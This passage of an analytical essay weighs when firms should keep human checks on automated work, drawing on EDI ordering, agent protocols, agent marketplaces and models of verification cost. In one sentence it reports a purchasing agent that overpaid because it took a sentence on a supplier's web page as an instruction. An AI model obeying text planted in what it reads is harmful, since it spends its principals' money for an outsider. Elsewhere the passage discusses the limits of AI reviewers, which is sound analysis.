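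The evidence supports the direction of change in this account better than the date. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* examined 850 performances in tournaments from 2005 to 2008 that let people use engines freely, and compared them with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. It used a stronger engine from 2013 to assess the moves. Performances with human involvement took 85 of the top 100 places for matching that engine's moves, but their errors were slightly larger on average than those of the engines alone. The engines' advantage on errors came largely from one series of matches, which generally allowed more thinking time. It is therefore unclear whether people were helping or doing harm at about the time Gwern says the balance changed.

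People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players can use engines and have days to choose a move. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes beating the Russian correspondence champion in a 2017 event with a new move he had prepared before the game. In another game, the engines of the time rated castling highest, but it led to an endgame with an extra pawn and no way to win. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

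People stopped making a difference in correspondence chess when engines based on neural networks began to play moves too good for people to improve on. Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence championship, but one of his few wins came from a clerical error, and he reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win. Speed can't explain the change, because being slow is no disadvantage in correspondence chess. The draws don't show that people do harm, because two excellent engines might draw without them too.

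At least one result from live play suggests that engines may do better without human partners. In a large 2017 tournament open to both engines and human-engine teams, an engine came first and the best team came third.

### One order, on paper and by computer

Like approval, handoffs between organisations cause delay, because people often read information from one computer and type it into another. Electronic data interchange (EDI), which dates from the 1970s, avoids this by sending orders, invoices and other business documents between firms' computers in a standard format.

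GS1 UK's *EDI Cost Savings Report* (2010) compares ordering on paper with ordering by electronic data interchange (EDI). In the paper process, a retailer's buyer checks the stock figures, types an order into the purchasing system, prints it, and posts, faxes or emails it to the supplier. Someone at the supplier then types it into another system. The buyer occasionally phones to ask whether the order has arrived. The process typically takes three to five days.

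With electronic data interchange (EDI), the buyer still checks the stock figures and decides what to buy, but software then creates the order and sends it. The supplier's system records the order and returns an acknowledgement automatically, so nobody has to phone. The process takes a few minutes. By itself, EDI removes only the people who carried information between the two computers.

The receiving computer can process the order because nothing in it needs interpretation. The quantity is always in the same field. Standard numbers identify each product, business location and pallet, so the order doesn't rely on descriptions like "the usual lager".

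Sending the data directly also avoids typing errors. At the 0.29% error rate that Garza and colleagues found for single data entry, about 11% of orders with 20 fields will contain at least one error if the buyer and the supplier each type them. EDI eliminates the supplier's typing, and the buyer's too if the order comes straight from stock records. However, it also transmits any wrong quantity already in the order. A clerk who receives an order for 1,000 cases from a pub that normally buys ten might phone to check, but a computer will process it unless someone has programmed it to flag unusual orders.

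At the pub company Mitchells & Butlers, one of GS1 UK's case studies, pub managers still order and receive goods, but staff deal with invoices mainly when there is an exception. After a manager places an order, the system receives an acknowledgement within half an hour. Before delivery, the supplier sends an electronic list of the goods with their product codes. The manager compares this list with the delivery note and confirms receipt, and the system updates the stock. When the invoice arrives, the system checks it against the list before paying. If the two don't match, it alerts a member of staff and provides a scanned copy of the delivery note.

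Denmark's public sector has also sped up invoicing, apparently without removing the people who approve invoices. Since February 2005 its institutions have accepted only electronic invoices, about 15 million a year. Staff used to pass each paper invoice around for approval, data entry and filing. Now the invoice goes straight into the accounting system and someone approves it online in a few seconds. GS1 UK cites an estimate that this saves ten minutes per invoice, or €120 million a year.

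### Measured savings

GS1 UK puts the saving from EDI at £14 per order, £8.50 per invoice and £12 per advance delivery notice. It estimates that British grocers saved £650 million a year. These figures include savings from fewer disputes and faster-moving stock as well as less paperwork. GS1 UK manages and promotes the standards, so it has an interest in high estimates, but other estimates are higher. *An analysis of the economic effects of improper electronic data interchange methods* (Garlick, 2022) cites a claim that a paper order can cost $70 or more to process and an electronic one less than $1. A firm would do better to time its own clerks than to rely on either source's figures.

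*Business Value of Information Technology* (Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur, 1995) provides stronger evidence because it uses a decade of records from the car maker Chrysler's assembly centres. After allowing for differences in production volume, model mix and parts complexity, it estimates that better exchange of information with suppliers saved about $60 per vehicle. Preparing and sending documents electronically brought the total to more than $100 per vehicle, or $220 million a year. More than half of the saving may therefore have come from using better information to run the plants, which a comparison of clerks' wages would leave out.

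In US health care, CAQH (2025), an industry group that surveys insurers and providers, found that an administrative transaction costs a medical provider roughly $7 to $8 by hand and about $3 electronically. Automating the remaining manual transactions would probably save less than this difference on each one, because they may be harder than those already automated.

Adoption figures suggest that some exchanges are harder to automate than others. Insurers handle 98% of medical claims fully electronically, but only 40% of prior authorisations, in which they decide in advance whether to cover a treatment, and 24% of attachments, such as supporting medical records. The case for a treatment often doesn't fit into a fixed set of fields as easily as a claim does. CAQH (2026) estimates that a provider saves 15 minutes by sending a prior authorisation electronically and 4 minutes by sending an attachment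 that way.

Electronic exchange can also fail. In February 2024 a ransomware attack disabled Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between providers and insurers across the US. Staff submitted claims by hand while the industry moved traffic to other companies. This would have been much harder for providers with no one left who knew the manual process, so firms should subtract the cost of a backup when they calculate what automation saves.

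A firm can also pay for EDI and get little from it. Garlick studied a supplier that received its customers' orders electronically but had not connected the EDI link to its own business software, so it printed the orders every day and typed them in. The estimated loss was at least $143,710 over five years.

### Ten systems and 45 links

Two firms can agree on any format they like. If *n* systems all need to exchange data and each pair uses its own format, they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 45 for ten systems. With one shared standard, ten systems need only ten adapters, one for each system.

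| Systems | Links between pairs | Adapters to one standard |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 11 | 55 | 11 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

Without a shared standard, an eleventh system needs ten new links, but with one it needs only a single adapter. Competing standards reduce this advantage, because ten systems that must each support two standards need 20 adapters. The table assumes that every system must exchange data with every other, but the company Garlick studied gets more than 70% of its business from two customers, so two well-built links would cover most of its needs.

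Lacking a standard can be expensive. White, O'Connor and Rowe (2004), in *Economic Impact of Inadequate Infrastructure for Supply Chain Integration*, studied American car and electronics manufacturers for a US government standards agency. They found people retyping the same data at many points in the supply chain. Almost every firm used software to translate between formats, even where both systems nominally followed the same standard. Some suppliers had to run a different system for each big customer.

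White and colleagues estimated that logistics and accounting exchanges by phone and fax cost a typical car-parts plant with $30 million in annual sales nearly $500,000 a year. The cost would fall to about $400,000 with partial integration and to $150,000 with ideal integration. Partial integration would therefore achieve less than a third of the possible saving. A plant that connects its largest customers electronically still needs staff and systems for its other customers. By contrast, when one supervisor is shared among ten machines, the first changes save the most.

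White and colleagues estimated the cost for the whole car industry at just over $5 billion a year, about 1.25% of sales, and wrote that ideal integration could eliminate almost all of it. Their plant figures imply a saving of only about $3 billion, because an ideally integrated plant still spends 0.5% of its sales on these exchanges. The cost data came from only nine in-depth interviews, though larger surveys showed how common each level of integration was.

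Even if standards are worth this much, firms don't create them. White and colleagues point out that a standard benefits everyone who uses it, whether or not they helped pay for it, so each firm has a reason to leave the work to others. A large customer may also prefer its own format, since its suppliers bear much of the cost of adapting.

An established machine-to-machine channel is not always the fastest. *Private Network EDI vs. Internet Electronic Markets* compared two ways of buying from the US government's supply service. Orders through an Internet marketplace took significantly less time than those through a private EDI network.

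### Arthur's second economy

Once many firms have connected their systems, a single event can set off a long series of exchanges that no person sees. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave examples in *The second economy* (McKinsey Quarterly, 2011). A traveller puts a card into an airport machine and gets a boarding pass three or four seconds later. In that time, computers check the booking, the traveller's history, the security lists and the seat, and may adjust the seating to balance the aircraft. At the port of Rotterdam, people with clipboards used to register freight and phone the next destination. By 2011, a scanner read the shipment's radio tag and software informed the shipper, the depots and the destination.

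Arthur called the sum of these processes a second economy, one that people design but do not directly run. He estimated very roughly that it would match the physical economy in size in about two decades, around 2031. He also thought the US had lost more jobs to it than to other countries.

In *Where is technology taking the economy?*, Arthur (2017) shifts his emphasis from connection to judgement. He argues that computers first gave firms fast calculation, then links between their processes, and then, through cheap sensors and their data, the ability to recognise things and respond. He calls this ability "external intelligence" because it sits in software that any firm can use, rather than in the firm's employees. His example is a Chinese lending app that recognises a shopper's voice, looks up bank accounts and credit history, and makes the lending decision itself, offering a loan within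 seconds.

The forecast about size is hard to test because many exchanges between computers have no price. Arthur notes that free digital services can lower measured output even when people are better off. If machines provided everything at no cost, GDP would be zero. His examples are more useful as a description of what changed. They also show some work moving to the customer. At Oslo airport, Arthur checked in without meeting an employee, but he tagged his bag and put it on the conveyor himself.

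### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents bring back the problem of pairwise links, since each agent may need dozens of tools and each tool may serve many agents. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting AI models to tools and data. The owner of a tool runs a server that lists what the tool can do and which inputs it needs. Any agent that supports the protocol can read the list and send a request in the right form. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted the protocol in 2025, and by December of that year Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers. The count does not measure how much work agents do with the tools.

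Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which followed in April 2025, lets agents communicate with each other. Each agent publishes a "card" that describes its abilities, so other agents can find it and give it tasks.

A seller that receives an agent's order also needs to know that the customer authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, released in September 2025, uses digitally signed mandates that record what the customer allowed the agent to buy. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month. A shop that wants customers who use either protocol may need two adapters, like the car-parts suppliers with several large customers.

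### Agents on web pages and agents on programming interfaces

An agent can use a website as a person does, by clicking and typing, or it can send requests through a programming interface (API), which lets one program use another directly. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey of agents that operate screens, notes that even a simple task can take many clicks but may need only one API request. Each extra step requires more computing and adds another chance of error.

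*Beyond Browsing* (2024) tested AI agents on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on test websites. Agents that used only APIs completed 29.2% of the tasks, about 15 percentage points more than agents that only browsed. Agents that could switch between APIs and browsing completed 38.9%. The models are two years old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents, and the gap may have narrowed as models became better at using screens.

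The success of the mixed approach suggests that direct exchange is better where it is available, but that it often covers only part of a task. Many websites offer a limited API or none. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents find the undocumented interfaces that websites use internally and share what they find with other agents. This could save a lot of clicking, but a site's owner can change an undocumented interface without notice and may not want outsiders to use it.

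A user can watch an agent fill in a form on a web page and notice that it has chosen the wrong date. When the agent uses an API instead, the work happens out of sight, and *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* points out that this can make it harder for the user to see what went wrong. A firm that switches its agents from web pages to APIs may therefore save time and computing but spend more on checking, unless it also keeps a readable log.

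### Agents that trade with each other

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which customers' agents search for goods and services and negotiate with sellers' agents. The best models came close to the ideal result for customers only when the search worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer.

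That result complicates the argument from speed. A seller in such a market would have a strong reason to remove people from its quoting process, because a person who spent a minute considering a quote would lose the sale. But the customer would gain almost nothing from the faster reply and might get a worse product. Speed helps the seller only because the buyer's agent chooses badly. If the buyer had the agent wait and compare several offers, sellers would have time for human approval again.

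*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) tested agents that bargained over the prices of consumer goods. Some models consistently got better deals than others, and some agents exceeded the buyer's budget or accepted unreasonable prices. A firm that lets its agent trade without approval therefore needs to know how well the agent bargains compared with the other side's, as well as how often it makes mistakes. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may bargain better, but one side's agent could still be better than the other's.

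### When machines can read what people write

When EDI began, computers clearly dealt more easily with other computers than with people. A computer then could not process a written order such as "same as last month, but two extra cases". Someone had to turn the order into data, and a firm could avoid paying that person by having the customer's computer send the data instead.

Language models can now read ordinary correspondence, as Microsoft's payables agent does with emailed invoices, so a firm can automate its own side of an exchange while its suppliers and customers keep writing as they always have. This weakens the case for removing people simply because they don't communicate in fixed formats. The change matters most for small suppliers, who often could not afford electronic data interchange (EDI).

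Using a model to read orders from email is still less exact than receiving the data in fixed fields. If the model extracts each field correctly 99.9% of the time, about 2% of orders with 20 fields will contain an error, and someone has to find those orders. An adapter to a shared standard is probably worth its fixed cost for a customer that sends thousands of orders a month, while a model that reads email probably makes more sense for one that sends a single order a month.

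Free text is also easier for an attacker to exploit. The purchasing agent in Darapaneni and colleagues' example overpaid because it treated a sentence on a supplier's web page as an instruction. A field that accepts only a number can't contain such a sentence, so a fixed format can be worth keeping for safety even after models can read everything else.

Standards and language models both leave some problems of meaning unsolved. A field called "delivery date" could mean the day the goods leave the warehouse or the day they arrive. Two systems can exchange it without error for months while one firm plans its production around the wrong day. Messages can also be incomplete. US dental offices can check a patient's insurance electronically, but according to ADA News' *Benefit verification drives increased administrative spending in dental offices*, the automated replies often lack the details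 they need. Staff then go back to the insurers' web portals, which all have different formats. AI agents could search the portals, but they couldn't supply details that the insurer hasn't published.

The hardest disagreements are about authority. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. Amazon objected that the agent accessed its store without permission and did not identify itself, while Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. The agent could already read the pages and place orders, so better technology would not have resolved the dispute. A signed mandate can prove that a customer authorised a purchase, but it can't oblige a shop to accept the agent or settle who pays if the agent buys the wrong thing while staying within its limits.

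Firms can often get the benefits of direct exchange while keeping the people who make decisions. Removing a clerk who only retypes orders saves time and prevents errors, and the firm loses little except the chance that the clerk would have noticed something odd. Removing the person who decides whether to place the order is a separate choice, which speed justifies only if the time saved is worth more than that person's judgement. This is often true in high-speed trading, but rarely when delivery takes two days.

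## The cost of checking automated work

A firm that gives work to an AI agent usually still has to pay someone to check the result. This cost, *K* in the decision rule, depends on how long a check takes, how often the agent fails and how much work it does between checks. Checking less often saves time, but the agent is more likely to make a mistake before the next check.

### One check for several steps

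Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, modelled this choice. They treat a process as a sequence of steps, the smallest units of work that a firm can give to a person or a machine. A chain is a run of consecutive steps that AI completes with a human check only at the end. If the output fails the check, AI repeats the whole chain. The expected human time for a chain is

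*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

where *t* is the time a person needs to give the instructions and check the final output once, and each *q* is the probability that AI succeeds at one of the steps.

Suppose an analyst writes a weekly sales report. Collecting the figures takes 8 minutes by hand, and writing the summary takes 15. AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and each check takes 10 minutes, so checking a step until it is right takes 10/0.9 = 11.1 minutes on average. If the firm considers each step alone, the analyst should collect the figures, because 8 minutes is less than 11.1, and AI should write the summary, because 11.1 is less than 15. The total is 19.1 minutes.

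If AI does both steps and the analyst checks only the finished summary, the expected time is 10/0.81 = 12.3 minutes. The firm therefore saves time by removing the analyst from a step that the analyst does faster than AI. Adding that step to the chain requires no extra check, and the higher chance of failure adds only 1.2 minutes on average, whereas collecting the figures by hand takes 8 minutes.

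The result reverses if AI succeeds at collecting figures less than about 58% of the time. The chain then takes more than 19.1 minutes, and the analyst should go back to collecting the figures.

Giving AI a step it usually fails can sometimes shorten the whole process. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, with times read as minutes, the first step takes a person 25 minutes, and AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and AI gets it right only 30% of the time. AI succeeds at the third step 90% of the time, and checking it takes 4 minutes. If a person does the first two steps and AI does the third, the process takes 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, it takes 15.6 minutes. Doing the second step by hand would break the chain of AI steps, so someone would have to do or check the first step separately.

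The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps, but a firm can find the cheapest without trying them all. It works through the process in order and finds the lowest cost of getting to the end of each step. At each step, it compares doing the step by hand with using each chain that could end there. For a process with 20 steps, this takes 230 comparisons.

### How long a chain should be

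The table applies the same formula to longer chains, again with a 10-minute check and a 90% success rate at every step.

| Steps in the chain | Chance that the whole chain succeeds | Expected human time per chain | Expected human time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 11.1 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
| 2 | 81% | 12.3 minutes | 6.2 minutes |
| 5 | 59% | 16.9 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 10 | 35% | 28.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
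| 20 | 12% | 82.3 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 40 | 1.5% | 677 minutes | 16.9 minutes |

Human time per step is lowest for chains of nine or ten steps, even though these fail almost two-thirds of the time. If AI succeeded at each step 99% of the time, the best length would be about 100 steps, and human time would fall to about 0.27 minutes per step. Cutting AI's error rate by 90% therefore cuts human time per step by about 90%.

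These figures assume that checking ten steps takes no longer than checking one. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that a longer chain may need a longer check, but point out that chaining still saves time as long as the extra checking takes less time than the added step would take by itself. But longer checks can shrink the saving a lot. If each additional step adds one minute to the check, the best chain has six steps and takes 4.7 minutes per step. If each adds five minutes, the best chain has three steps and takes 9.1 minutes per step, not much better than checking each step separately.

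A firm can also save money by employing a lower-paid checker, because in the model nobody needs the skills for the steps inside a chain. Suppose a specialist who costs $5 a minute can do a job in five minutes. A junior employee who costs $1 a minute can check an AI's attempt in one minute, and the AI succeeds one time in eight. On average, the AI route takes eight minutes of human time instead of five, but it costs $8 instead of $25.

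This depends on the junior employee recognising the one good attempt in eight. The model's assumption that every check gives the right answer matters more for long chains, because they fail more often. If a checker catches 90% of failures, about 16% of the ten-step chains that pass the check are still wrong. If the checker sees only the final output and catches half the failures, 48% of those that pass are wrong.

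### The order of the steps

A firm gains more from AI if the steps that AI does well come one after another. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. A person needs 8 minutes for an easy step. AI succeeds at it 70% of the time and each attempt needs a 6-minute check, so using AI for that step alone would take 8.6 minutes on average. A person does a hard step in 6 minutes, and AI is much worse at it.

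If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm should do everything by hand, for a total of 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are adjacent, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. Only the order of the steps differs, so the firm could not find this saving by counting the steps that AI can do.

AI can, for instance, do the background research, slides and examples for a lecture in one block before the lecturer looks at any of it, whereas a tutor does similar work in small pieces between a student's questions.

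Chaining can also make the benefits of better AI arrive suddenly. In another of the paper's examples, a process has one hard step and one easy one, and AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI and the process takes 14 minutes. As quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.92, the firm uses AI only for the easy step, and the time falls gradually to about 10.3 minutes. Above that level it chains both steps, and the time drops to 4 minutes as quality approaches 1. More than half the total saving comes from this last small improvement in quality. A firm that gained little from AI a year ago may therefore gain much more from a slightly better model.

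### Evidence that firms use AI in chains

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from a US occupational database. Anthropic's data on millions of conversations with its Claude models indicated which of these tasks people do with AI. The database doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in order.

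If chaining saves money, tasks done with AI should be next to one another. The average run of such tasks was 1.45 tasks long, noticeably longer than in 1,000 versions of the data with the task order shuffled.

Occupations should also use AI less if their AI-suited tasks are scattered. To measure scattering, the researchers merged adjacent AI-suited tasks, then divided the number of pieces of work that remained by the original number of tasks. Among occupations with the same share of AI-suited tasks, the share of tasks done with AI was 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in this ratio. That result used a broad definition of AI-suited tasks. With a narrow one, the estimates were too imprecise to show an effect.

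The most convincing test compares similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task just before it did, and the same held for the task just after. Among tasks involving the same detailed activity, the effect fell to 4 or 5 points, and tasks two places away had no effect.

Using a language model to order the tasks is an obvious weakness, and different prompts produced orders that only partly agreed. Demirer and colleagues largely answer this objection for business processes in the October 2026 version of the paper. They use descriptions in which practitioners recorded the order of their own work, and report the same three patterns.

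More seriously, the data don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps. Someone who asks Claude for an outline, corrects it and then asks for a draft has used AI for two adjacent tasks without chaining them. Similar tasks also tend to be adjacent, so AI use could cluster even if people chose the best method for each task separately. Counting only the tasks that Anthropic's data classified as automated made the effects smaller and often statistically insignificant. The average run was 1.45 tasks, so many of the "chains" contain a single task.

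The data cover only Claude, and about a third of the tasks people did with it counted as manual because privacy filtering hid how people used Claude for them. The researchers don't claim to show causation. Their results are consistent with chaining but are weak evidence that firms already remove checks to save time.

### Reviewing every failed attempt

For a large piece of work, such as a new software feature, a careful review takes longer the more work there is. A firm also has to review the failed attempts, since it doesn't know in advance which ones they are. The expected number of attempts for each success is

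*A* = 2ˣ, where *x* = (*h* / *T*)ᵏ

Here *h* is the number of hours a skilled person would need for the task. *T* is the agent's time horizon, the length of task, also in human hours, at which it succeeds half the time. The exponent *k* describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. If *k* is 1, the agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour, as Toby Ord suggested in 2025. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the work goes on. Gus Hamilton later found that values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models fit the data about as well as a value of 1. The value for people was about 0.37.

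Suppose *k* is 0.7 and the time horizon is five hours. Computing costs $17.60 per hour of human work the agent replaces. Reviewing an attempt takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task, and both that person and the reviewer cost $150 an hour.

The agent succeeds at an eight-hour task 38% of the time, so the firm pays for 2.6 attempts on average. These attempts cost $998 in total, including $629 for review. A person would cost $1,200, so the agent is somewhat cheaper.

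A 40-hour task is five times as long as an 8-hour one, but using the agent costs 37 times as much. The agent succeeds only 5% of the time, so the firm pays for almost 20 attempts. The total cost is $37,172, compared with $6,000 for a person. Review alone costs $23,427, so the person would be far cheaper even if computing were free.

### Longer time horizons

A five-hour time horizon is out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's horizon by testing it on tasks that human experts have also done. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve to the model's results, and the horizon is the human completion time at which the model's success rate is 50%.

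In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range is wide partly because the model could already do most of the tasks in the test. METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and researchers had estimated the human times for many long tasks instead of measuring them.

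Newer models probably have longer time horizons. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the long-run trend, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a doubling every four months. Projected from 12 hours in February 2026, horizons would reach about 32 hours by December at the slower rate and about 68 at the faster one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

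The table recalculates both tasks and keeps every other assumption the same.

| Time horizon | Agent's cost, 8-hour task | Agent's cost, 40-hour task | Review alone, 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $998 | $37,172 | $23,427 |
| 12 hours | $642 | $9,526 | $6,004 |
| 32 hours | $495 | $4,281 | $2,698 |
| 66 hours | $446 | $3,102 | $1,955 |
| Person instead | $1,200 | $6,000 | |

With a 12-hour horizon, the agent costs about half as much as a person for the eight-hour task. It still costs more than a person for the 40-hour task, because review alone costs as much as the person. With a 32-hour horizon, the agent costs less than a person for both tasks. The break-even horizon for the 40-hour task is about 19 hours, which the leading models have probably passed.

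Uncertainty about a single model can still change the decision. The 40-hour task would cost about $33,000 at the bottom of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $3,100 at the top. The cost also depends on *k*. If the risk of failure stayed constant, the task would cost about $19,200 with a 12-hour horizon, twice the figure in the table.

Under these assumptions, the firm can afford about 3.2 attempts for each success, however long the task is, so it should use the agent for tasks up to about twice the agent's time horizon. The firm would gain more from cheaper review than from cheaper AI, because free computing would extend that limit to 3.3 times the horizon, while free review would extend it to five times.

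The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the agent. One is that a failed task is worth trying again. An agent that succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks may always succeed at some and always fail at others, and retrying the ones it can't do wastes money. If the firm instead allowed one attempt and gave the task to a person if the agent failed, the eight-hour task would cost $869 on average with a 12-hour horizon, still less than $1,200.

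The other assumption is that a firm could use any work that passes METR's tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a coding benchmark's tests, citing the quality of the code and its failure to follow the project's conventions. If a firm also rejected half of the attempts that would pass METR's tests, the eight-hour task would cost $1,283 with a 12-hour horizon, slightly more than paying a person to do it.

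#### Splitting a long task

A firm can lower the cost of a long task by splitting it and reviewing each piece. With a 12-hour horizon, dividing the 40-hour task into five eight-hour pieces cuts the cost from $9,526 to about $3,200. Review time here grows with the amount of work, so reviewing five short pieces takes no longer than reviewing one long piece. Fewer checks are better in the chaining model because every check there takes the same time, so each additional one adds to the total cost.

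A firm should therefore let AI run longer between checks when a reviewer can judge the final output quickly, and check more often when the reviewer has to read everything anyway. The 40-hour example leaves out the cost of splitting up the work and fitting the pieces back together, which can be large if the pieces depend on one another.

Splitting a task also helps only if shorter tasks are easier for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, though it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Cutting a half-hour task into two-minute pieces would therefore add checks without making AI much more likely to succeed at each piece than at the whole task.

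### Catalini, Hui and Wu on the cost of verification

If review is already the larger cost, it will matter even more as computing gets cheaper. Catalini and colleagues build their model on this difference. In simplified form, the two costs for a task are

cost to automate = difficulty / (computing × knowledge)

cost to verify = wage × delay / experience

Knowledge includes public information and the firm's own data. Delay is the time before anyone can tell whether the output was right. It is a fraction of a second for a program that won't compile, but years for an investment in a new company. Experience lets a person judge the output before the result is known.

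More computing power does not lower the cost of verification, and hiring a more experienced checker doesn't always lower it either. Suppose a novice earns $40 an hour and needs three hours for a check that an expert can do in one. The novice's check costs $120, so the expert is cheaper at $100 an hour but not at $150.

The model sorts tasks into four zones.

| | A person can affordably verify the output | Nobody can affordably verify the output |
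|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. They expect the gap to widen, which would put more tasks into the runaway risk zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The gap can be a misleading measure of that zone's size. If half of all tasks are cheap to automate and half are affordable to verify, the gap is zero, but the two halves could contain entirely different tasks, which would put half of all tasks in the zone.

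Like Bainbridge, they expect experienced checkers to become scarcer once machines do the work people used to learn from. Experts who correct an AI's output also produce data that can teach the AI to work without them. Today's cost of checking is therefore a poor guide to the cost in ten years. But MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) adds that AI could train new experts faster by letting people practise on simulated cases.

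Verification is less certain to stay expensive than computing is to get cheaper. MIT Sloan describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". People can't read much faster, but a firm can give them less to read. A reviewer who sees a short list of unusual payments will finish sooner than one who reads every invoice.

The model's conclusion also follows partly from its definitions. Catalini and colleagues classify a check that a machine can perform, such as a software test, as execution instead of verification. Verification is then only the checking left to people, so automation can't make it cheaper. Automation can only reduce its share of the work, and the practical question for a firm is how small that share can get.

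### Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

Automated checks can save money even if they miss some failures and a person still approves the final result. In the earlier example of the 40-hour task, an agent with a 12-hour horizon needs five attempts on average, four of which fail. Suppose an automated test costs nothing to run, never rejects good work and catches 90% of failures before anyone sees them. The reviewer then examines an average of 1.4 attempts instead of five, and the total cost falls from $9,526 to about $5,200, which is less than the $6,000 it costs to have a person do the task.

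Someone still has to write the test, and in this example the firm could spend about five hours of a person's time on it before the agent lost its advantage. If the firm repeats similar tasks, it can spread that labour cost over all of them, so automated checks are most valuable for frequent, standard work.

Software suits this approach because a program can run thousands of tests in minutes. But a test covers only what its author thought of. The maintainers who rejected half the changes that passed objected to things the tests didn't measure.

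Mathematical proof allows a stronger check. If someone states a claim in a formal language, a small program called a proof checker can confirm that every step of a proof follows from the steps before it, however long the proof is and whether or not its author is trustworthy. Engineers can use the same method to prove that a piece of software meets a formal specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification describes what the firm wants, but the specification can be much shorter than the software. A firm can't write a formal specification of a good marketing plan.

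An AI reviewer can examine work that no test covers, but it may have the same faults as the agent it reviews, especially if both use the same model. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of ordinary failures, but half of the agent's failures come from blind spots the two share. The reviewer then catches only 45% of all failures, and the 40-hour task costs about $7,400. The reviewer would have to catch at least 73% to make the agent cheaper than a person.

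Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking AI can produce false confidence for this reason. Their warning applies most strongly where nobody measures what share of errors the reviewer catches. Anthropic measured its automated check for dangerous commands and found that it caught far more of them than people did. Using a different model as the reviewer should also reduce the risk.

The evidence is less encouraging for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI is easier to train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. It is therefore likely to be weaker at both doing and reviewing the work that is hardest to check automatically.

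### Firms that let agents skip human review

Surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat suggest that firms became more cautious in the summer of 2026 about relying on automated checks alone. VentureBeat asked whether organisations let AI agents change live systems without human review if the changes pass automated evaluation. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

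About 118 of the 140 respondents to August's survey worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Of these, 32% already allowed some unreviewed changes and 24% were preparing to. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

VentureBeat found the rise from 20% to 42% statistically significant, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but differences between the two groups of respondents might. The surveys drew on separate sets of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and August's group included more people with the final say over buying AI. The share fell even further among these senior respondents, from 88% to 61%, so the change in seniority doesn't explain the fall. Two surveys a month apart can't establish a trend across all firms, and they don't show why respondents were more cautious.

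The firms kept using automated checks, and use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% of respondents to 59% over the same month. Of Plumb's respondents, 30% said human review would be the kind of reliability spending that grew most in the next year, and 21% said automated evaluation. Many firms seem to want automated checks to reduce the number of faults that reach a reviewer, while a person makes the final decision.

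Of the August respondents whose organisations test AI before releasing it, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed internal tests in the previous year and then caused a failure that affected customers. This figure doesn't measure how reliable the tests are, because a firm that releases a thousand changes a year is likely to have at least one such failure even if its tests are very good. To decide whether human review is worth its cost, a firm needs to know how many of its own releases failed after passing, what those failures cost, and how many of them a reviewer would have caught.

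## Connected tasks, exceptions and hidden work

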